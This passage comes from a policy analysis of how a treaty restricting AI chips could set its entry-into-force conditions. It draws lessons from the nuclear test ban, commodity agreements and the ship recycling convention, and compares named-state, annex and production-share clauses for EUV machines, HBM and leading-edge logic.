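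In March 1996, British diplomats proposed a formula that covered only the eight states, but other governments objected that it would put India, Israel and Pakistan on the same level as the recognised nuclear powers. The negotiators therefore needed a neutral criterion that included all eight without singling them out. The chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, first tried a list of 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the planned network.

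Ramaker then turned to reactor data. The final list consists of the 44 states that were participating members of the Conference on 18 June 1996 and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with research or power reactors. The word "participating" excluded Yugoslavia, which could not take its seat during the wars of its breakup, and Iraq, which the United States did not want to give a veto.

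To require ratification by eight states without singling them out, the negotiators also required it of 36 others, including Bangladesh and Peru. Even if each of the 44 had been 99 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all of them ratifying would have been only 64 per cent.

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had also warned in June 1996 that India would not accept the treaty as it stood, and she said in July that anyone who insisted on listing India did not want the treaty to enter into force. The British thought a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, whose signature would then isolate India and lead it to join. Pakistan voted for the treaty but declined to sign it. Johnson thinks that China, Russia and the United Kingdom would all have accepted a less strict clause. Part of the evidence is a Russian memo, known only from a former American official's recollection,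 proposing that the five recognised nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves.

China, by contrast, won concessions before it signed. It had long argued for a right to conduct nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but according to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, it settled for a clause allowing a future conference to consider the idea, subject to two rounds of consensus. In August 1996 it also secured a rule requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve any on-site inspection. Indian commentators complained that negotiators had reopened a supposedly final text for China and ignored India's proposals. India then blocked consensus in Geneva, and Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

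Ratifications came quickly at first, and 30 of the 44 states had ratified by the end of 2000, according to the dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025). Indonesia became the thirty-sixth in February 2012, and none of the 44 has ratified since. Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, which reduced the total to 35. When Tonga ratified in July 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO (2026), counted 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. Tonga is not one of the 44, so nine of the required ratifications were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Six of the nine belong to the original eight, while Egypt, Iran and North Korea are on the list only because of the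 reactor criterion.

Several of the nine are waiting for one another. Pakistan has said that it will sign once India does, and Egypt and Israel have linked their approval to a wider peace in the Middle East, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia said it withdrew its ratification because the United States had not ratified. Its withdrawal also showed a weakness of long waits, since a treaty's rules on leaving apply only once it is in force. Until then, the protections in Scher and colleagues' withdrawal clause would not bind states that had ratified early.

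Much of the test ban nevertheless operates. A Preparatory Commission has existed since November 1996, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321, along with 14 of 16 laboratories. In 2006, when the network was only about 60 per cent complete, it detected North Korea's first test, an explosion smaller than a kiloton. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from the test. However, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

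Inspectors, however, cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. The United States has accused China and Russia of conducting very small tests, which both deny, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that inspections could address such accusations.

A looser clause would not have solved this problem by itself. In August 1996 India proposed letting the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications, and under that rule it would be in force today. But its inspectors would still have no right to enter China, which would not be a party. A looser clause might have added pressure to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and Johnson credits American ratification in April 1997 partly to the Clinton administration's warning that the convention would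 otherwise start without Americans in important posts. The NPT required ratification by its three depositary governments and forty other states. It took effect in 1970, and China and France joined in 1992. That pressure has limits, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

### What carries over to chip suppliers

The test-ban holdouts that matter most are states whose own weapons the treaty would constrain. India wanted to keep a nuclear option, and nobody offered it anything of equal value. A chipmaking state, by contrast, would be a required party because of what it sells. The Dutch government would give up ASML's revenue and some control over who enters its factories. Other states can compensate it for the lost revenue, which makes a deal more likely than it was with India but also makes demands for payment more likely.

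The United States is the exception, because it both supplies chip technology and develops the most advanced AI. Its record on the test ban is discouraging, because it signed on the first day but the Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also among the 44, and all three ratified within three years of signing. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT and gave up almost nothing more by ratifying the test ban, whereas a chip agreement would restrict some of their largest companies.

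Interim cooperation is also harder to arrange for chips. A government can refrain from nuclear testing on its own, and seismometers abroad can detect most violations. No instrument outside Taiwan can count the processors that leave a Taiwanese factory. The monitoring network still offers a model. Its stations are spread across 89 countries, and by the end of 2025 the Preparatory Commission had signed agreements or arrangements with 50 of the host governments, although the treaty was not in force. Chipmaking states could admit teams to count chips on similar terms while their parliaments debated the main agreement. But India's withdrawal of its stations shows that a state that offers such help may not ratify.

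The test ban and an AI agreement differ most in how much harm delay does. The test ban has survived thirty years of waiting because no state except North Korea has openly tested this century. AI developers have not agreed to a comparable pause. South Korea took three years to ratify the test ban. If chipmaking states took as long to ratify an AI agreement, and the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a training run at the draft's ceiling would then produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation when they signed.

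## Production-share conditions in commodity and shipping treaties

The test ban treaty gave Bangladesh and Peru the same power as the United States to keep it from taking effect. Treaties on raw materials usually weight each state's ratification by its output, exports or imports instead. To steady the price of tin or rubber, governments needed the agreement to cover most of the trade, and they cared less about which countries made up that share. They also expected some governments to ratify late and agreed in advance what would happen if they did.

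Most of these clauses divide states into producers (or exporters) and consumers (or importers). Each group has to reach its own threshold, so extra producers can't make up for missing consumers. An annex usually fixes each state's share in advance. If ratifications fall short on the target date, a lower threshold allows *provisional entry into force*, a temporary start among willing states. Governments count towards this lower threshold even if they have only promised to apply the treaty provisionally. If the lower threshold isn't met either, the Secretary-General of the United Nations invites the governments that are ready to a meeting, where they can decide to start applying the treaty among themselves.

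### Tropical timber

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 promotes trade in tropical timber and the sustainable management of the forests it comes from. Likumi.lv's *The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement* (2006), the text in Latvia's official legal database, provides for three stages in Article 39:

1. The agreement would start definitively on 1 February 2008 or any later date, once 12 producer governments with 60 per cent of the producers' votes and 10 consumer governments with 60 per cent of global tropical timber imports had joined. The reference year for imports was 2005.
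2. It could start provisionally between 1 February and 1 August 2008 with 10 producers holding 50 per cent of the votes and seven consumers accounting for 50 per cent of imports.
3. If neither had happened by 1 September 2008, the willing governments would meet to decide whether to go ahead.

The producers' votes depend only partly on production. Of 1,000 votes, 400 are split equally among three regions (Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America with the Caribbean) and then equally among the producers in each region. Another 300 depend on each state's share of tropical forest, and the last 300 on the value of its net timber exports over three years. The African states then divide their region's total equally, which gave Gabon, a major exporter, 18 votes and Rwanda 17.

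Annex A gives Brazil 157 votes, Indonesia 131 and Malaysia 105, for a total of 393. These three could not have blocked the agreement alone by staying out, because the other 40 listed producers held 607 votes and only 600 were required. They could have blocked it if any other state with at least eight votes had also stayed out. Guatemala's absence would have been enough, since its eight votes would have brought the remaining total down to 599, but Haiti's seven would have left exactly 600.

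That calculation assumes that every other producer ratifies, but many did not. Together, Annex A and the dates in the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* show how slowly the votes accumulated.

| Date | Producers that had joined | Their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2008 | 1 | 105 |
| 1 September 2008 | 4 | 150 |
| 8 July 2009 | 12 | 390 |
| 2 December 2010 | 19 | 514 |
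| 14 November 2011 | 23 | 588 |
| 7 December 2011 | 24 | 605 |

Producers reached the required number of governments in July 2009 but did not have enough votes until 7 December 2011, when Benin, with 17 votes, signed and ratified. The agreement took effect that day, three years and ten months after the target date. The provisional threshold of 500 votes did not shorten the wait, because producers passed it in December 2010, more than two years after it had stopped applying. A lower threshold with no closing date would have been more useful.

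Brazil did not ratify until October 2013. If it had joined by April 2010, producers would have had 611 votes that month, about twenty months before they reached 600. So a large state without a veto can still cause a long delay if enough smaller states are also slow.

The delay did little harm because the International Tropical Timber Organization, which an agreement of 1983 had set up, carried on in the meantime.

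The threshold also applied only to entry into force. The agreement continued after Canada withdrew in April 2013, and Canada rejoined in 2023. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally end just because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force. An AI agreement would need a separate clause if it were meant to lapse when a chipmaking state left.

### Natural rubber and coffee

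Exporters and importers of natural rubber concluded an agreement in February 1995 to steady its price. It relied on a *buffer stock*, a store of rubber whose manager bought when prices were low and sold when they were high. The articles in Tractatenblad (1996), the Dutch treaty series, required the manager to use the whole stock if necessary to keep the price within a set range. Exporters and importers paid for the stock according to their trade shares. A large importer that stayed out would therefore have enjoyed steadier prices at the others' expense, which is a good reason to set high thresholds for entry into force.

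Article 61 required governments with 80 per cent of net exports and 80 per cent of net imports to join before the treaty could take effect definitively, according to the text on the Lithuanian parliament's website. For it to take effect provisionally, governments with 75 per cent of each had to join before 1 January 1997.

The clause gave five states vetoes without naming any of them. UNCTAD's *Status of signatures, provisional applications, ratifications, acceptances and approvals* (1996), a note by the United Nations trade and development body, lists Thailand with 33.2 per cent of exports, Indonesia with 31.1 and Malaysia with 28.0. Each could have prevented the agreement from taking effect, either provisionally or definitively. Japan, with 21.7 per cent of imports, could have prevented it from taking effect definitively but not provisionally. The United States had not yet signed when UNCTAD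 compiled the list, but subtracting the other importers' shares from the 1997 total, which included the United States, gives it about 28.8 per cent of imports, enough to prevent both.

According to UNCTAD's *Decision* (1997), all five exporting states, with 97.329 per cent of exports, had joined by 6 February 1997, but the 15 importing states that had joined had only 73.484 per cent of imports, which was below the threshold for a provisional start. SUNS's *Natural Rubber Accord's Provisional Application* (1997), a news report from Geneva, records that China and Italy had signed but gone no further. Italy was a medium-sized importer with no veto and apparently no objection to the agreement, yet its 3.754 per cent of imports alone would have been enough to meet the threshold.

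The willing governments met in Geneva that day and put the whole agreement into force provisionally among themselves for up to twelve months. They risked little because the market price was above the reference price, so the buffer stock manager had no authority to buy and the members had nothing to pay for yet. The agreement would have ended automatically if the members had not agreed on a next step within the twelve months. Such a deadline is a useful safeguard for a treaty that starts below its threshold, because it keeps a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent through inaction.

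The agreement entered into force definitively eight days later, on 14 February 1997, according to the United Nations' *International Natural Rubber Agreement, 1994*. Article 61 allowed this through either further ratifications or a vote of the members.

The threshold had also risen over time. The 1979 rubber agreement needed 65 per cent on each side to start provisionally, and governments reached this in October 1980, as a United Nations treaty record shows. Its 1987 successor needed 75 per cent and started provisionally in December 1988. The importers' 73.5 per cent in 1997 would have easily met the 1979 threshold. Nothing in the rubber market meant that an agreement could work at 75 per cent but not just below it, so the willing governments could reasonably ignore the shortfall.

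The agreement ended despite high participation at the start. After prices fell, Malaysia and Thailand, which together had 61 per cent of exports in the annex, gave notice that they would leave. The members voted on 30 September 1999 to end the agreement, and it terminated on 13 October. The threshold measured only each government's willingness to join, so it could not show how long each would accept low prices.

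The International Coffee Agreement of 2022 is less ambitious than the rubber agreement because it does not try to control prices. To take effect, it needs ratification by governments with two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes. If ratification takes too long, willing governments can bring it into force by mutual consent. The European Union has well over a third of the importers' votes, so the agreement cannot reach the full threshold without it. Governments adopted the text in June 2022 but had not brought it into force two years later. The 2007 coffee agreement continued to operate in the meantime, as the earlier timber agreement had.

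### Tin

The Sixth International Tin Agreement is the main warning against starting below the threshold. It too had a buffer stock, and its governing council could limit members' exports to keep prices up. The United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982) required governments with 80 per cent of production and 80 per cent of consumption for a definitive start on 1 July 1982, or 65 per cent of each for a provisional start. If neither looked likely by 1 June, the willing governments would meet.

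They met in Geneva that June and agreed to begin provisionally on 1 July. The annex shares of the states that took part add up to 79.0 per cent of production and 49.0 per cent of consumption. Producers were one percentage point short of the full threshold, and consumers were far below even the lower threshold. The United States (26.9 per cent of consumption), the Soviet Union (9.1 per cent of consumption) and Bolivia (15.6 per cent of production) were absent.

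Malaysia's 35.15 per cent share of production in the annex gave it an unusual power to veto entry into force. The other producers together held 64.85 per cent, just short of the 65 per cent required even for provisional entry into force. A slightly lower threshold or slightly lower Malaysian output in 1980 would have removed that veto. The table compares the largest shares in the three treaties.

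| State and measure | Share | Could alone prevent a definitive start | Could alone prevent a provisional start under the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, tin production | 35.15% | Yes | Yes |
| United States, tin consumption | 26.91% | Yes | No |
| Thailand, rubber exports | 33.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia, rubber exports | 31.1% | Yes | Yes |
| United States, rubber imports | About 28.8% | Yes | Yes |
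| Malaysia, rubber exports | 28.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, rubber imports | 21.7% | Yes | No |
| Brazil, timber votes | 15.7% | No | No |

In October 1985 the International Tin Council, which ran the buffer stock, could no longer pay the £897 million it owed to banks and metal brokers. The London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading, the price fell by a third within weeks, and mines closed around the world. The member governments refused to cover the debts, and creditors eventually settled for a fraction of their claims.

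*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) traces the agreement's failure to several causes, so having too few members at the start does not fully explain it.

The missing states weakened the agreement. It was meant to have a buffer stock of 50,000 tonnes, with governments financing 30,000 and borrowing covering the rest. Because members had left, governments financed only 20,000 tonnes. At least seven of the states that started the agreement, including Japan and West Germany, contributed nothing to the stock. The text allowed provisional members to do this if they gave up their votes on the buffer stock. The consumers' 49 per cent therefore overstated the support behind the agreement. The rubber agreements of 1987 and 1995 were stricter and counted a provisional member towards the threshold only if it accepted its full financial commitment.

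Tin from outside the agreement did more damage. Members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years to support the price, which made it profitable for others to sell more. Brazil, whose mines had the lowest costs in the world, raised its exports by more than half in 1984 to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold a similar amount, much of it tin that members' export limits should have kept off the market. The United States also sold tin from its strategic stockpile.

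A stricter entry-into-force clause would have done little about any of this. The annex gave Brazil only 1.23 per cent, based on its net exports in 1980, so governments could have met a threshold of 80 per cent, or even 98 per cent, without it. Brazil's output then grew from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988. The annex shares were also percentages of the total for nine listed producers, not for the world, and the list left out China, a major producer. The United States had sold large amounts from its stockpile even while it belonged to the previous agreement.

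A severe recession also reduced tin consumption to 85 per cent of production in 1981, and manufacturers were learning to use less tin or replace it with other materials. The council nevertheless raised its price range late that year. When some members later wanted a lower minimum price, Malaysia alone could block the change, because major decisions required two thirds of the producers' votes and two thirds of the consumers' votes. A large producer can keep the power it has under a share condition after the treaty takes effect if votes are also allocated by production.

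The council became insolvent because of how it paid for its purchases. It borrowed heavily, traded in contracts for future delivery, and told even its own members little about its position. By October 1985 it was responsible for about 120,000 tonnes of tin that it would probably have to sell, equal to eight months of world consumption. Exchange rates made this worse. The council set its minimum price in Malaysian ringgit, a currency linked to the US dollar, but arranged most of its finance in sterling. The dollar's rise increased the minimum price from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. When sterling recovered that spring, the tin the council had pledged as security lost value in pounds, and the banks wanted more.

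Mallory concludes that the problems began in the late 1960s, when governments added raising producers' earnings to the agreement's aims, and that exchange rates then pushed the council into insolvency. On this evidence, low participation made the collapse more likely but was probably not enough to cause it. With the same few members but a lower minimum price and no debt, the council might have achieved little, but it could not have left £897 million unpaid.

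### Ship recycling

The Hong Kong convention on ship recycling sets standards rather than prices. Old ships contain asbestos, oil and heavy metals, and workers dismantle most of them in a handful of countries, often on beaches. The convention requires shipowners to record hazardous materials on board and recycling yards to meet safety and environmental rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in May 2009.

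The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling could enter into force only after at least 15 states had joined. Their merchant fleets had to make up at least 40 per cent of world tonnage, and their recycling capacity had to equal at least 3 per cent of their own fleets' tonnage. Capacity meant the most that their yards had recycled in any one year of the previous ten. Without the capacity test, the convention could have required shipowners to use approved yards when hardly any existed.

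The three per cent test requires more recycling capacity whenever a state with a large fleet joins. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries and no significant recycling industry, helped meet the tonnage test but made the capacity test harder to meet. The tests could therefore conflict unless recycling states joined at about the same time.

Five states (Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey) recycle nearly all the world's large ships. Turkey and India joined the convention in 2019, and its conditions were met on 26 June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined. The IMO then counted 22 states with 45.8 per cent of world tonnage and recycling capacity of about 23.8 million gross tonnes, or 3.3 per cent of their fleets. That was roughly 2.2 million more than the minimum of about 21.6 million for fleets of that size. India and Bangladesh each recycle several times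 that surplus in a busy year, so the capacity condition would not have been met if either had stayed out.

Neither was strictly a required party, however. If Bangladesh had refused, Pakistan and China together could probably have supplied enough capacity. Such alternatives limit what any one state can demand in exchange for ratifying, but they exist only when several states can do the same work, which is not the case for making EUV machines.

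The convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption and following the two-year waiting period in its text. In the meantime, the European Union used its own law to apply similar rules to ships flying its members' flags.

### From commodities to chips

Tin from Malaysia can replace tin from Indonesia, so it makes sense to add up their shares and test whether the total is large enough. Shares of different chipmaking steps can't be added in this way, because memory from South Korea can't replace a lithography machine from the Netherlands. A coalition with 80 per cent of the industry's revenue might still lack a whole step. The ship recycling convention is a better model because it has a separate condition for something that the rest of the treaty can't work without.

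Separate tests would also change the meaning of a near miss. When rubber importers reached 73.5 per cent instead of the required 75, the agreement could operate almost as planned. If an AI agreement fell short because Taiwan had not ratified, it would not legally cover most production of advanced logic chips. A meeting of willing states would still be worthwhile, but they would need to consider which production was missing as well as how much, and perhaps start only the duties that did not depend on it, such as registering existing data centres.

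The agreements differ even more in purpose. Under Article 34, the timber agreement does not authorise any restriction or ban on timber trade, whereas an AI agreement like MIRI's would depend on trade restrictions. If a timber importer stays out, the organisation's budget and statistics suffer, but the remaining members can still manage their forests. A chip supplier outside the AI agreement could sell other non-members the chips that members are trying to deny them.

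Tin is the closest precedent because treaty members deliberately held back supply, which created incentives for outsiders that would also exist for chips. An embargo raises the price outside suppliers can charge and rewards smuggling. Southeast Asian smugglers moved some 14,000 tonnes of tin in a single year, and chips are far better suited to smuggling than metal. By MIRI's 2025 figures, one H100 cost about $31,000, roughly the inflation-adjusted price of a tonne of tin in early 1985.

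Chipmaking should be harder for new suppliers to enter than tin mining. Brazil already had rich deposits and needed no technology that its rivals could withhold, yet it took about five years to become a serious problem for the tin agreement. A newcomer to EUV lithography would probably need about ten years. But even in an industry as old as tin, the annex's reference year quickly became misleading. Chip companies' market shares can shift within months, so an annex based on a single past year could be out of date before most parliaments had voted. Drafters could keep the figures predictable by setting a date on which they would be recalculated once if the treaty had not yet taken effect.

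Delay would also do more harm with an AI agreement, because no earlier agreement would be in place while governments waited. Governments could wait years for the timber and coffee agreements because earlier ones still covered most of the same work.

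## Naming the required states or defining them by production

Negotiators who want certain chipmaking states to ratify an AI agreement before it takes effect can name those states or describe them by what they make. The four clauses below illustrate the choice and are not from any existing draft. They cover only suppliers, so an agreement led by the United States and China would also have to require ratification by those two as AI developers. The clauses use "participant" instead of "state" because Taiwan's statehood is disputed.

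- Named list: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States have ratified it."
- Fixed annex: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after every participant in Annex 1 has ratified it. Annex 1 lists each participant that had at least 15 per cent of world output of leading-edge logic, EUV machines or HBM in 2025."
- Live threshold: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the ratifying participants account for at least 75 per cent of the combined value of world output of leading-edge logic, EUV machines and HBM over the latest four quarters."
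- Separate tests: "This Agreement enters into force 30 days after the ratifying participants account for at least 75 per cent of world output of leading-edge logic, at least 75 per cent of EUV machines and at least 75 per cent of HBM."

In all four, a participant's output is what factories on its territory produce, whoever owns them.

### What each clause would require today

The named list gives five participants a veto. Anyone can check whether they have ratified.

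The fixed annex would include the Netherlands, which has the only factory for complete EUV machines, and Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic. It would also include South Korea, whose two producers had 79 per cent of HBM revenue in each of the last three quarters of 2025. It would leave out the United States, whose factories made no complete EUV machines, almost no HBM and at most about a tenth of leading-edge logic. Drafters would have to add design software or other chipmaking equipment to bring the United States in as a supplier.

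Japan's place on the list would depend on how the annex credited HBM made by Micron, an American company. Micron had 21 per cent of HBM revenue in late 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it fabricated the memory in Japan, then packaged and tested it in Taiwan. Japan would pass the 15 per cent mark if the annex credited HBM to the place where factories process the wafers, but would have no share if it credited HBM to the place of packaging. Neither result would reflect photoresist and coating machines, which give Japan most of its control over chipmaking.

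Under the separate tests, ratification by Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would be necessary and sufficient. If each state had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all three ratifying would be 73 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the five on the named list. Adding the United States as a developer would reduce the 73 per cent to 66 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure matters less than it appears to, because cutting all three thresholds to 50 per cent would not remove any state's veto. Only the Netherlands makes EUV machines, so any EUV threshold, even 1 per cent, would require its ratification. Other states produce too little to meet a logic threshold above about 10 per cent without Taiwan, or an HBM threshold above about 18 per cent without South Korea.

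The live threshold is the only one of the four clauses that could let the agreement take effect without covering a vital step. If buyers spent $100 billion a year on leading-edge logic, $65 billion on HBM and $15 billion on EUV machines, Taiwan would account for $90 billion of the $180 billion total and South Korea for about $54 billion. These round numbers are assumed, but buyers do spend far less on the machines than on the chips. Together, Taiwan and South Korea would reach 80 per cent, so the agreement could take effect while the Netherlands remained free to sell EUV machines to anyone.

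Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. With these figures, the other states together have 92 per cent of the total, so Dutch ratification would be necessary only if the threshold were higher than that. At 95 per cent, the Netherlands would have a veto, but so would any other state with more than 5 per cent, and Micron's HBM alone would account for about 6 per cent. Drafters could instead give each step a third of the weight, whatever its value, and set the threshold above two thirds, but separate tests would be a simpler way to do the same thing.

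### Who could block at each HBM threshold

The table shows which states could block entry into force, depending on how the treaty assigned Micron's output. It uses the second-quarter shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), which gives the two Korean companies 83 per cent and Micron 18 per cent.

| How the treaty assigns Micron's HBM | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
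|---|---|---|---|
| To the United States, by headquarters | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, United States |
| To Japan, by place of wafer fabrication | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, Japan |
| To Taiwan, by place of packaging and testing | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea, Taiwan |
| Half each to Japan and Taiwan | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea alone; Japan and Taiwan only together |

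At 50 and 75 per cent, the clause in effect requires South Korea to ratify, because its output alone exceeds either threshold and the other states cannot meet either one without it. A 90 per cent threshold would give a second government a veto too. Which of three governments held it would depend on the definition used, even with no change in who makes what.

When production is counted by headquarters, these three thresholds would have given the same results in every quarter from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but at 80 per cent the United States would have lost its veto during that period. Drafters should therefore choose a threshold well away from the level at which any large producer gains or loses a veto, even if a rounder number looks more natural.

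The places where HBM is made are also changing. Micron plans a new HBM factory in Hiroshima that should start shipping around 2028, according to TrendForce's *Micron to Build a New Memory Chip Plant in Japan* (2025), and it is adding DRAM and HBM capacity in Taiwan. It also broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore that is due to start operating in 2026. A treaty that credited HBM to the country where it is packaged might soon have to count Singapore as a producer.

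Headquarters are no more stable than factories and are easier to move. The OECD's *The chip landscape* gives the example of STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker incorporated in the Netherlands with headquarters in Switzerland and factories in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial datasets treat it as Swiss or Italian.

### Defining leading-edge logic

Taiwan's share of advanced logic depends heavily on the cutoff for "advanced". The OECD includes every process below 20 nanometres. In September 2025, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million such wafers a month, adjusted to a standard size, compared with 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. The OECD counts 48 factories able to make these chips, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies a world total of about 3.5 million and shares of roughly 45 per cent for Taiwan and 24 per cent for the United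 States.

Taiwan's share is much larger by other measures. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports an earlier TrendForce estimate that Taiwan had 68 per cent of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below and 80 per cent of capacity that uses EUV. Intel probably accounts for part of the gap with the OECD's figures, because its American factories mostly make its own processors and may be missing from a count of foundries.

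| Definition | Taiwan's share | Could Taiwan alone block at 50%? | Could Taiwan alone block at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logic below 20 nm (OECD, by capacity) | About 45% | No | Yes |
| 16/14 nm and below (TrendForce, by capacity) | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Processes that use EUV (TrendForce, by capacity) | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced logic by place of production (Stimson Center) | About 90% | Yes | Yes |

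With a broad definition and a 50 per cent threshold, the agreement could take effect without the state that makes nearly all AI processors. A 75 per cent threshold would prevent this, but under the OECD's definition the United States would be about one percentage point short of a veto of its own.

A very narrow definition can also go wrong. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). If a treaty had defined "leading-edge" as 2 nanometres and counted only products on sale that quarter, TSMC's share would have been zero, even though it was making NVIDIA's Rubin AI chips on its 3-nanometre process. Companies also choose their own names for process generations, and Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* finds that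 these names increasingly hide how little leading processes differ in performance.

A treaty could avoid generation names by counting the AI chips it is meant to control. MIRI's draft already measures computing clusters in H100 equivalents, and drafters could measure logic output in the same unit, crediting each processor die to the place where it was made. Cheap phone chips and Intel's laptop processors would then no longer count. But wafer capacity data would not be enough, and somebody would have to learn from TSMC and its customers how many AI dies each line produced.

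### Who measures and who certifies

Most of the information a treaty would need is private, and governments often help keep it that way. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for more of ASML's DUV machines, but it left the resulting sales to China, worth billions of euros, out of its public reports on sensitive exports. The foreign ministry told Reuters that readers could easily trace the figures to specific companies, according to The Edge Malaysia. The usual way to protect a company's figures is to publish only a national total, but this doesn't hide them when the country has only one producer. With two producers, as South Korea has for HBM, each can subtract its own sales from the total to find its rival's.

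Secrecy about sales figures does not harm the treaty for EUV machines, because ASML is known to make all of them. Precise figures matter only where several states share a production step and their combined share is close to the threshold.

Published estimates are too rough for those cases. 권 reported that Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 had HBM revenue growing 33 per cent at Samsung and 11 per cent at SK hynix. Bernstein's revenue estimates and these growth rates together imply that SK hynix sold about 5 per cent more than Samsung in the second quarter, while Counterpoint's market shares for that quarter imply about 50 per cent more. Both companies are South Korean, so the disagreement would not change the country's total much, but an error of that size between companies in different countries could create or remove a veto.

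Even one firm's estimates of market share change. In August 2026 Counterpoint put the Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of second-quarter DRAM revenue at 7 per cent, as Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share*. By September it had raised this to 10 per cent. Different market definitions can matter more. TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue in 2025 at 69.9 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). For 2026, the research firm IDC expects TSMC to have 44 per cent of a broader market that it calls Foundry 2.0 (Zeng 2026).

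Some trade agreements solve the problem by naming an outside source for the figures. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve Pacific countries signed in 2016, could take effect without all twelve if at least six that together produced 85 per cent of the group's 2013 economic output completed their legal procedures. A footnote in the *Final Provisions*, as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), specifies International Monetary Fund data in US dollars at current prices, which left almost no room for dispute over the shares.

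No comparable source exists for chips. The OECD's database comes closest, but it covers only wafer fabrication, which leaves out lithography machines and packaging, and it groups high-bandwidth memory with other memory. It relies on two commercial suppliers, whose lists of Samsung's logic processes differ from each other and from Samsung's own. It also probably understates Chinese capacity, because some companies there have little incentive to report it. The OECD concludes that existing commercial data are insufficient to answer key policy questions.

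Alternatively, companies could give their records to an independent auditor, who would tell the depositary only whether the ratifying states have reached the threshold. Companies would reveal less, and the depositary would not have to judge chip statistics. The auditor would still need a definition that producers cannot easily manipulate. It would also need access to records in states that have not ratified, since their output is part of the world total, but those states would have no duty to cooperate. The treaty should therefore specify which published estimate the auditor may use if a company refuses.

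Governments would have reasons to distort production figures in either direction. One that wanted concessions would prefer a share large enough to give it a veto, while one under pressure from China or its own chip industry might prefer a share too small for its ratification to be required. Ordinary business decisions could hide such distortions. SK hynix moved some HBM capacity to ordinary memory after delays with its newest product, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). If the threshold were based on current production, a similar move would lower South Korea's share, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether the motive was commercial or political. If a fixed annex named the required states, manipulating the figures after adoption would not change whose ratification was needed.

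### Choosing between the clauses

| Clause | Certainty | Adaptability | Openness to manipulation | Diplomatic offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Very high | Very low | Low, apart from bargaining over who goes on it | High, above all over Taiwan |
| Fixed annex | High once negotiators agree on the data | Low unless the treaty provides for an update | Moderate before adoption, low afterwards | Moderate |
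| Live threshold | Low | High, but may miss a whole step | High | Low |
| Separate tests | Complete for EUV machines, moderate for logic and HBM | High with live data, low with fixed data | Moderate, mainly through definitions | Low to moderate |

A formula does little to hide which states it requires. In August 2015, before the Trans-Pacific Partnership was complete, Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* reported that the 85 per cent rule would in practice require ratification by the United States and Japan. Neither country objected to that description, and Japan had proposed the rule. India, by contrast, objected to the neutral-looking reactor list in the test ban treaty because it did not want the treaty at all. Governments take offence at being pressed to join against their will, and careful wording cannot change that. Wording can still help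 with Taiwan, where the name itself is in dispute.

Separate tests with shares fixed in an annex seem best. They cover each step, require only three suppliers today, and let everyone calculate in advance which combinations of ratifications are enough. Output should count toward the state where it is made, for the same reasons that apply to inspections, and a 50 per cent threshold would be high enough if logic chips were defined narrowly. Live data would be attractive only if production were moving quickly. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. Under a 75 per cent threshold based on live data, that share would give the United States a veto as a supplier, which it lacks today on the Stimson Center's figures.

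### Changing the list before the treaty is in force

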